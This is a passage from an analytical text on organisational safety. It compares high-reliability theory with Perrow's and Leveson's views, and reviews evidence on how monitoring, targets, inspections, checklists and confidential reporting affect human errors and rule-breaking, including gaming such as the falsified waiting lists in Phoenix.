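In this research, the carriers had a great deal of redundancy and worked well, which suggests that extra checks don't always make things worse. They also seem to have relied less on written rules than one might expect. Dekker cites observers who found that crews had written down little about how to handle aircraft and learned it at sea. The redundancy came from people who watched one another's work and could step in, which is different from several people signing the same form.

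However, the research was not designed to test whether these practices caused the good safety records. Bourrier explains that the group chose organisations it already considered highly reliable and never intended to study a large sample. Less reliable organisations might have had many of the same practices. Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied.

In her own fieldwork at four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, Bourrier found that staff often informally adjusted the rules at some plants and rarely did so at others. She traced the difference to how each plant organised its work. The gap that Dekker describes therefore depends partly on choices that managers can change.

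### Leveson's criticism of both schools

Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories for defining their terms too loosely. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as highest risk and manufacturing as lowest. Yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash, while oil refineries and chemical plants often have accidents. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow treated whole industries as if every plant had the same design, and compared industries with very different hazards. For example, bakeries and refineries both transform materials, but only refineries contain enough energy and toxic material to kill people nearby.

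One criticism of the Berkeley research is that its sites were less complex and tightly coupled than they appeared. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. The sites also had stable, well-understood technology, whereas most companies have to keep changing their products and processes.

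Leveson and colleagues also question leaving decisions to people on the spot. Calling off a landing on an aircraft carrier is almost always safe, because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so the airport has to design its procedures to keep the two aircraft apart.

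A further objection is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe. As the *Mars Polar Lander* approached Mars in 1999, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, so three copies of the same software would also have shut down the engines too early.

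Leveson and colleagues instead propose a *systems approach*. Engineers first decide which events the system must prevent, then set limits on how its parts and people may behave together, and check that something enforces those limits. At Fermi 1, one limit would have been that nothing may block the fuel inlets. Anyone proposing to add zirconium plates would then have had to show that the plates could not block them. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts, for example by shaping connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires.

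This approach still depends on people thinking of the right hazards. If nobody at Fermi 1 imagined a plate breaking off, a formal analysis might have missed it too. A systematic search would make that less likely, but it takes time and produces more documents.

Much of Perrow's basic idea is compatible with this criticism. If air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, that supports his view that tight coupling is dangerous. Leveson and colleagues call his identification of complexity and coupling an important contribution. But a critic could say that they, too, classify systems as loosely coupled after learning that the systems are safe. The design details they cite make this classification more convincing but do not remove the problem.

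### What evidence could settle the dispute

Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. Testing the theory properly would mean rating systems from their designs, without seeing their accident records, and then comparing accident rates among systems with similar hazards.

In a 2001 study of American oil refineries, Frederick Wolf measured each refinery's complexity from its design and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous materials. This supports Perrow's argument, and the study avoids comparing different industries. But a complex refinery usually has more equipment that can leak, so a test of this kind has to separate the effect of interactions between parts from the effect of having more parts.

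A good safety record, like that of the shuttle's early flights, is weak evidence that a system is safe. Even if the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation were 2 per cent a year, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of going 60 years without one. A single detonation wouldn't prove that such accidents are inevitable either, because a careless organisation could have an accident even in a simple system.

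Near misses are more common than disasters, but Perrow's supporters and critics can interpret them differently. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined dangerous incidents involving American nuclear weapons. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. Nothing exploded at the predicted time, and no one retaliated. Supporters can cite the unexpected interaction between a test and a warning system, and critics the safeguards that prevented a war.

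Researchers could get better evidence about high-reliability practices by introducing them at some refineries or hospitals and not at others, then comparing how often small accidents occur. If Perrow is right, the most complex and tightly coupled sites should still have a higher accident rate than simpler ones, even with good practices. The difference should become very small if the Berkeley group's more optimistic followers are right.

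Researchers could use a similar comparison to test individual safeguards if plants introduced them at different times. They would need to count all accidents before and after each change, including those the safeguard was not meant to prevent. Investigations alone give a distorted picture, because investigators can identify a safeguard that caused an accident, as at Fermi 1, but seldom record the accidents a safeguard prevented.

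## How people change their behaviour when they are monitored

People who are monitored may work harder, as their managers intend. They may also lose concentration, feel less responsible for what they do or alter the figures their managers rely on. These reactions can increase the errors that monitoring was meant to reduce.

### Feedback that draws attention from the task

Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, define a feedback intervention as giving people information about how well they are doing a task. Their earlier paper, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations in experiments spanning most of the twentieth century. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 66 per cent of those who received none. But people did worse with feedback in more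 than a third of cases, or 38 per cent according to the textbook *Performance Management*.

Small experiments sometimes give negative results by chance, and these had about 39 observations per effect. If feedback always had a true benefit of 0.41, about one in ten experiments of that size would show harm. The actual share was almost four times as high, which agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's conclusion that sampling error could not explain the negative results. They also found that harm did not depend simply on whether the feedback was good or bad news. The 607 effects came from only 131 studies, according to CEBMa, a centre that reviews management research, so many of them shared participants.

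Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback redirects people's limited attention, and that it tends to do harm when it moves attention from the task to the self. A typist who learns that she often hits the wrong key with her left hand can think about her fingers and correct the fault. If she learns instead that she is the slowest typist in the office, she may start thinking about her reputation or her job, which leaves less attention for typing. Both messages could be true and come from the same records. Feedback can also direct her attention to an intermediate level, the gap between her speed and her goal, and noticing that gap can make her try harder.

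Comparisons between the experiments, summarised in John Hattie and Helen Timperley's 2007 review of feedback in education, partly support this theory. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.47 standard deviations when it posed little threat to self-esteem, but by only 0.08 when the threat was large. The average gain was 0.09 for feedback containing praise and 0.34 for feedback without it. The theory can explain this too, since praise makes people think about themselves. But the experiments that used praise may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the task. Kluger and DeNisi also called their theory preliminary.

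A supervisor who responds to a rise in errors by posting everyone's ranking on the wall could therefore cause more errors. Telling each person which step went wrong uses the same data and is less likely to do harm.

### Electronic monitoring at work

Employers now collect much of this information automatically, by recording calls, counting keystrokes or tracking vehicles. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 independent samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had more favourable attitudes when their employer monitored them openly and less invasively.

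*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a separate meta-analysis of 70 samples, found similar results. Some of the samples provided data on more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
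| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means violating an organisation's norms, for example by wasting its resources or deliberately working slowly. A correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and this behaviour is small. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 54 per cent of the monitored employees would violate norms more than the typical employee, compared with 46 per cent of the others.

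The results also varied widely between studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimated, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of settings. Employees or their coworkers reported all the rule-breaking. Only one of these studies took place in a laboratory, so we cannot tell from the correlation whether monitoring led to misconduct or was a response to it.

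Monitoring may slightly improve performance in some workplaces, despite the near-zero overall result. When the monitoring system gave employees feedback, its correlation with performance was 0.05, though this estimate was compatible with no effect. Those systems also had the strongest links with stress (0.27) and lower job satisfaction (−0.31). An employer might therefore gain a little output but make its staff considerably more stressed and less satisfied with their jobs.

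Other researchers have reported clearer gains in performance. Wendy Carroll (2006) concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that electronic monitoring was associated with better performance, but she examined it only as a way of giving feedback. In *The Invisible Eye?* (2014), Devasheesh Bhave found that call-centre employees' call quality was higher when assessments were closer together. In his second study, more frequent monitoring was again associated with better performance and had no significant link with counterproductive behaviour. Assessors in the first study were scoring call quality, so its improvement doesn't show how well employees did the unscored parts of their job.

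### Feeling less responsible

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, suggest why monitoring might cause misconduct. People behave well partly because they fear punishment and partly because they feel responsible for their own conduct. Someone who knows a supervisor is checking may leave it to the supervisor to decide what is acceptable.

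The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This correlation doesn't show that monitoring caused the behaviour, because companies with a theft problem have more reason to install cameras.

Thiel and colleagues dealt with that objection by running an experiment. They gave another 200 employees some tasks and warned half of them that their work was under electronic surveillance. All of the employees then had an opportunity to cheat, and those who had been warned cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The evidence that feeling less responsible caused the cheating is weaker, because the researchers controlled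 who was warned but not how responsible people felt.

The experiment also varied how fairly participants were treated. The administrator was either respectful or disrespectful, and participants either did or did not receive the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt they had been treated fairly. Fairness may have preserved their sense of responsibility, as Thiel and colleagues believe, but people who have lost a promised payment have another motive to cheat.

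Workplaces differ from this experiment because employers can usually dismiss people they catch. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant workers. Deterrence should be strongest when the system records the offence itself and punishment is likely. Software that counts keystrokes will not catch an employee stealing a computer screen, but it might still make that employee feel less responsible for behaving honestly.

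### The hidden costs of control

Control can also reduce what people do voluntarily. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006) with a game for two players, a principal and an agent. The agent has 120 units of experimental money and chooses an amount, x, to give up. The principal receives twice that amount, so the payoffs are

agent: 120 − x
principal: 2x.

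Before the agent chooses how much to transfer, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum, which was 10 units in the main version. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without the minimum and 10 units with it, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose it.

Agents gave an average of 23 units when the principal left them free and 17.5 when the principal controlled them. The average principal therefore earned 46 units by trusting the agent and 35 by controlling. With a minimum of 5 units, the gap was wider, about 25 units compared with 12. With a minimum of 20, control no longer made a significant difference. Many of the agents who gave less when controlled said they took control as a sign of distrust.

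Whether control benefits the principal depends on the share of agents who are selfish. Suppose the 10-unit minimum makes every selfish agent give 10 units more and every other agent give 8 units less. Control then raises the principal's earnings if more than 44 per cent of agents are selfish, and lowers them if fewer are.

This may help to explain why attempts to repeat the experiment had different results. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, described their repetition of the main version as unsuccessful. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran three repetitions with 364 people and mostly found small hidden costs. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 people. These largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to cancel the benefit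 of control. The same small team wrote all three papers, so they are not independent tests. FORRT's catalogue entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists the outcome as mixed.

When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave people hypothetical work scenarios instead of the game, their answers resembled those in Falk and Kosfeld's original questionnaire. They also ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and in that version the hidden costs of control did outweigh the benefits. People seem to react more strongly against control when the reaction costs them nothing. Surveys that ask employees how they would respond to monitoring may therefore overstate how much it would reduce their effort.

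The agents in this game could not give less than the minimum, so they never broke a rule. The experiment is evidence that control can reduce goodwill, not that it increases deviance.

Monitoring people can also make supervisors trust them less. In a 1958 experiment, the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had supervisors check one subordinate much more often than another, though both did equally good work. When the supervisors could later choose whom to check, they trusted the first subordinate less and kept checking him more. They had seen the second subordinate do good work with little supervision, but hadn't seen whether the first would do the same. Managers who always check someone likewise can't find out whether the checks are necessary.

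### Targets and gaming

A measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to influence it. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control.

Suppose a clinic can shorten its recorded waiting time by a day either by doing ten hours of extra work or by spending five minutes changing a date. Before there is a target, nobody gains from changing the date, so a shorter recorded wait probably means that patients are waiting less. If managers then reward short waits, changing the date becomes the quicker way to earn the reward. The records look the same as before, but a fall in the recorded wait is now only weak evidence that patients are waiting less.

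Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied how monitoring changed behaviour in the English National Health Service (NHS) in "What's Measured Is What Matters" (2006). From 2001 to 2005 the British government gave each NHS organisation in England between zero and three stars, mainly according to whether it met its targets. Chief executives of organisations with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror". They argued that it relied on two doubtful assumptions: that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole, and that managers would not game the measures.

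Managers can game targets in several ways. If they expect next year's target to rise with this year's results, they may hold back, which is called a ratchet effect. A single target for everyone gives good performers no reason to exceed it, and their performance may decline towards it. Managers can also neglect whatever the target leaves out. For example, Bristol Eye Hospital cancelled follow-up appointments so that it could see new patients within the target time, and a parliamentary committee heard in 2003 that an estimated 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

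Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded many arrivals just before eight minutes and very few just after, which would be odd if the times were accurate. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they classed that way ranged from under 10 per cent to more than half.

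Reported waiting times also fell substantially under the targets. Bevan and Hood accepted that some of this improvement was real, but without a systematic audit they could not say how much. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for harmful side effects of another English target, a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. They found large reductions in waiting and no evidence of the side effects they had expected. Gaming therefore does not always cancel the benefits of targets.

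### The waiting lists in Phoenix

The veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, is a well-documented case of false figures. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days. In May 2014, its inspector general published a review of a sample of 226 first appointments in primary care.

| | Official figures | Inspector general's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
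| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

Some schedulers found the next open appointment and recorded its date as the one the patient had wanted, so the computer calculated a wait of zero days. Inspectors also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but not on the official electronic list. The department considered waiting times, among other factors, when deciding managers' awards and pay rises. Some patients died while waiting, but the inspector general could not establish that the delays had caused their deaths.

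Managers base the size of a correction on the deviation they can see, so false figures distort the next correction. In Phoenix the official average wait was 10 days over the target, but the real one was 101 days over. A manager who added doctors in proportion to the reported excess would have added about a tenth of the number needed.

The effect builds up when managers keep making corrections. Suppose waits at a clinic grow by four days every month, and each month managers cut the wait by half of the excess they see. If staff hide a fixed share of the excess, the wait eventually settles at the levels in the table.

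| Share of excess that staff hide | Real excess | Reported excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 8 days |
| Half | 16 days | 8 days |
| Three-quarters | 32 days | 8 days |
| Nine-tenths | 80 days | 8 days |

The reported excess settles at eight days in every row because managers who see an excess of eight days remove four, which balances the monthly growth. If staff hide more of the excess, the real excess grows until the visible part reaches eight days again. The managers therefore cannot tell from the official figures whether patients wait 8 days too long or 80. They would need a separate source, such as a patient survey or an audit of appointment records.

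False figures can also direct help to the wrong place. If one clinic reports honestly and another does not, the honest clinic looks worse and may get more money, more pressure or a new manager. Pressure gives it a reason to start falsifying too. Senior managers who see waits fall after they set a target are likely to believe that targets work and make the next one stricter. A stricter target increases the temptation to falsify, and more falsification makes the target look even more successful. All the links in this loop are positive, so by Maruyama's method it is amplifying until someone checks the figures.

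### Rules that do not fit the work

People also break rules to get their work done. In *Inevitable violations?*, Catino (2026) argues that routine violations can come from a mismatch between written rules and the task. His simplest example, from a 1994 study, is a British Rail rule that barred shunters, the workers who join wagons into trains, from standing between two wagons if either was moving. Many couplings were too short to connect while the wagons' buffers were fully extended, so the best way to connect them was to stand between the wagons as they eased together. Anyone who replaced a shunter for breaking the rule would have had to work with the same short couplings.

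Catino's own research covers two Italian cases. Shortly before midnight on 30 August 2023, a train travelling at about 100 km/h killed five maintenance workers at Brandizzo station, near Turin. According to early findings, the traffic controller had refused permission in three telephone calls, but the railway's head of operations at the site let the crew start work. He may have mistaken a train that had just passed for the last one. Railway workers told Catino and journalists that crews often started early. The authorisation procedure relied on paper forms and dictated messages, and finishing late brought financial penalties.

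The word "inevitable" describes the shunters' violations better than the Brandizzo crew's. A shunter with short couplings could not do his job without breaking the rule. At Brandizzo, the penalties made a violation more likely, but the head of operations could still have waited and accepted a delay.

The other case concerns promotions in the Italian judiciary. A 2006 reform required a judicial council to choose court presidents and chief prosecutors on merit. Between 2014 and 2018, the six-member commission that assessed candidates received 1,050 applications, each with at least eight or nine reports, and calculated about 30 indicators for each candidate. Catino found that members often ignored these files while factions in the magistrates' association shared out the posts. However, the commission received about five applications a week, which seems demanding but possible for six people.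 The factions also gained power by sharing out posts, so self-interest may explain their behaviour just as well as the paperwork does.

Catino concludes that violations are most likely when a rule fits the work badly and the people who must follow it also oppose it. If managers respond to an accident by punishing the violator and reinforcing the same rule, the mismatch remains and people keep breaking the rule. He recommends changing rules to fit the work and getting the people who follow them to agree. Some rules should still slow work down, such as one that keeps people off a track until traffic stops. At Brandizzo, the better change might therefore be a faster way to get permission or a longer period without trains.

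Catino calls his analysis provisional. He chose cases in which widespread violations had already become public and reconstructed them from interviews, documents and news reports. To test his theory, researchers would need to compare workplaces whose rules fit the work badly with similar workplaces whose rules fit it well, including some where nobody had reported a problem.

### Does more control lead to more deviance?

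Deviance amplification in the strict sense is a loop in which control increases deviance and the extra deviance leads to more control. The experiment by Thiel and colleagues provides direct evidence that control increases deviance in a work setting, although only for cheating on a short task. In Phoenix, this effect is a strong inference because staff had little reason to invent short waits until the department began rewarding them. However, there was no comparison group without the target.

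The best experimental evidence for the first link comes from young offenders, who are closer to the people Wilkins had in mind. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues (2010) combined 29 controlled trials, covering 7,304 young people, that compared taking them through the justice system with diverting or releasing them. Those who went through the system later offended slightly more on average. Some of the others received counselling or other services, which may explain part of the difference.

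Researchers have mostly inferred that misconduct leads to more monitoring. Organisations commonly tighten control after a scandal, but none of these studies followed one organisation as monitoring increased misconduct and the misconduct then increased monitoring. Strickland's experiment suggests that monitoring can continue without any misconduct, which would make the loop harder to detect in company records.

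Even if both links exist, the loop may enlarge a problem only slightly. Suppose each extra unit of control causes a units of deviance, and each extra unit of deviance leads managers to add b units of control. An initial rise of one unit in deviance then produces ab more, which produces (ab)² more, and so on. If ab is less than 1, the total rise is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab).

When ab is 0.1, the loop adds about 11 per cent to the original rise in deviance and then settles. When ab is 0.9, the final rise is ten times the original, and when ab is 1 or more, deviance keeps growing until something else stops it. Deterrence lowers a and can make it negative, in which case the loop counteracts the original rise. No one has yet measured both a and b in the same workplace.

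## When monitoring reduces errors

Electronic monitoring of employees did not improve performance on average in the meta-analyses, but some kinds of monitoring may work well. The strongest evidence that monitoring reduces harm comes from studies of workplace inspectors and pollution auditors, because the sites they visited or the methods they used were assigned at random.

### Randomly chosen safety inspections

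Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had accidents, which makes their effect hard to measure. A bad year, like a red month in a hospital's report, may be due to chance, and the next year will then look better. If 1,000 identical workplaces average four injuries a year, about 51 will have eight or more by chance. Injuries at those 51 will fall by about 54 per cent the next year even if inspectors achieve nothing.

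California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions, using records from 1996 to 2006. Relative to the comparison group, inspected workplaces had 9.5 per cent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 per cent lower injury claim costs. Inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

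A review by the U.S. Department of Labor rates this evidence as moderate. Levine and colleagues did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but were not inspected, so they built the comparison group by matching. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more convincing.

Inspections can also change what employers record. According to the blog Thinking Slowly (2012), inspectors often demand better records, which can make injuries seem to rise. An employer might instead discourage workers from making claims. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them would have raised the average cost of the remaining claims. The two results above imply that this average fell by about 18 per cent.

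The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, gives results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving days off work than the others over about four years, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces received an inspection, and 24 per cent of the others received one within the next three years, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection.

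Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented, excluding what employers spent on improvements. They calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

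### Auditors who do not depend on the firms they audit

Private auditors, unlike government inspectors, often work for the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

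Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, like the ambulance response times recorded just under eight minutes. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

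Duflo and colleagues had independent measurements to compare with the auditors' reports, so they could show that the auditors had become more honest. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring better people.

In a separate experiment published in 2018, the same four researchers doubled how often Gujarat's pollution regulator inspected some plants, which increased compliance only slightly. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme violators than inspections where the regulator's staff chose the plants. Changing the auditors' incentives therefore did more good in Gujarat than adding inspections.

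### Hand hygiene with and without monitoring

Hospitals can monitor staff far more often than an inspector can visit a factory. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined a system that tracked whether individual caregivers cleaned their hands when the rules required it. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Caregivers in general follow hand-hygiene rules less than half the time.

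Hand-washing compliance rose substantially when individual monitoring began, then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years it had fallen back to where it was in the first month of monitoring. That was still well above the level before monitoring, and the researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

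Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept the sensors in the dispensers, so Staats and colleagues could still measure hand-hygiene compliance. It fell below its level before the programme. Caregivers may have started cleaning their hands because of the system rather than for the patient's sake, which fits the loss of responsibility that Thiel and colleagues described. But the units that stopped weren't chosen at random. A unit may have dropped the system because its managers had lost interest in hand hygiene, and that alone could have reduced compliance.

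If the decline after monitoring ended was a real effect, a short trial could do harm. Suppose a ward's hand-cleaning rate rises by 20 percentage points for a year and then stays 5 points below its starting level. After four years at the lower level, the losses would cancel out the gain. The study measured how often staff cleaned their hands, not how many patients caught infections, so the benefit to patients remains uncertain.

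### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist makes an operating team monitor itself. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first incision. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported large improvements at eight hospitals around the world that had adopted it. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist.

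| | Before checklist | After checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Eight hospitals: deaths in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario: deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. This range includes a useful benefit, but not the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found.

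One explanation is that surgical teams did not use the checklist properly. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, is among those who doubt such figures. At one Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. If the same was true in Ontario, and a completed checklist reduced deaths by 43 per cent (the combined estimate from three earlier studies), deaths would have fallen by about 17 per cent overall. That is within Ontario's margin of error, so poor use could account for the whole difference.

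Surgical teams may have used the checklist poorly because of how Ontario introduced it. The province did not require formal team training, and Urbach told Newsday that a checklist may do less when the government imposes it than when motivated staff develop their own. Publishing completion rates also rewarded hospitals for ticking the boxes, whether or not the team stopped to talk.

The first results may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Journals are also more likely to publish successes than failures. However, critics of the Ontario study argued that hospitals needed more than a few months to learn to use the checklist well.

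A trial at two Norwegian hospitals provides stronger evidence for the checklist. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments began using it, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

Inspections and checklists aim to prevent failures, but organisations can also learn from past failures. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined rocket launches, where failures are hard to conceal. It found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

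*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* questions the usual method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and past failures. If rockets fail purely at random, the number of past successes still grows between one failure and the next, while the number of past failures stays the same. Among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails therefore always has the most past successes, which makes success look harmful. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the method offsets this apparent harm by making past failures look helpful, even though nobody has learned anything.

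The researchers demonstrated the problem using records of American liver transplants. With the usual method, they found strong evidence of learning in the real records, but an effect about twice as large when they replaced the outcomes with random ones. They then tested whether a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next transplant at the same centre safer, and found no such improvement across more than 111,000 transplants. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1.1 per cent.

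A temporary problem at a centre, such as a shortage of experienced staff, could cause two deaths in a row. The new test also covered only the previous ten transplants, so it could miss lessons that take months to put into practice. The test does not prove Madsen and Desai wrong, but their result needs support from a method that finds no effect in random data.

Organisations can also lose what they have learned. An article in The Space Review describes how the loss of a Delta rocket to a wiring fault in 1986 led the American launch industry to inspect its wiring, test how insulation wears and introduce tools and procedures to prevent damage. Twelve years later, another rocket failed because of the same type of fault.

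Organisations could learn these lessons from near misses, with much less harm. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied whether airlines learn from near misses, using American airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. The result matches the laboratory experiments in which people were reassured by a lucky escape.

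### Confidential reports in aviation

An airline can learn from a near miss only if it hears about the incident. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about when to descend and narrowly escaped the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines.

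In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence. They send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn people who can correct urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

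Each report helps other crews but could get the pilot who files it into trouble. The promise of protection removes much of that risk. It also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because a pilot who expects the regulator to find out what happened is better off having filed a report.

The reports reveal hazards that accident investigators would otherwise discover too late, but they cannot show how common a hazard is. A rise in reports about one airport might mean more danger, more traffic or more publicity for the scheme. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, and there was no comparison group of airlines without confidential reporting.

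### Why recorded errors can rise as work gets safer

Any monitoring that encourages people to report creates a problem for those who want to measure its effect, because

recorded errors = actual errors × share detected.

Suppose a hospital makes 20 drug errors a month and detects a quarter of them, so it records five. After it introduces a new reporting system, actual errors fall to 15, but staff detect 60 per cent of them and record nine. Recorded errors have risen by 80 per cent even though actual errors have fallen by 25 per cent, so a manager who looks only at the records may cancel a system that works.

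In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. They found more errors in units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74.

Edmondson suspected that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart reviews had also found.

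This pattern supports her explanation, although eight units are too few for precise estimates. She could not measure how many errors the units actually made, so good leadership might have reduced errors, increased them or made no difference.

A low count of reported errors is just as ambiguous as a high one. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, found fewer reported medication errors where nurses watched carefully for problems and trusted their manager. Because these nurses trusted their manager, fear of reporting probably does not explain the low count, but the count still leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

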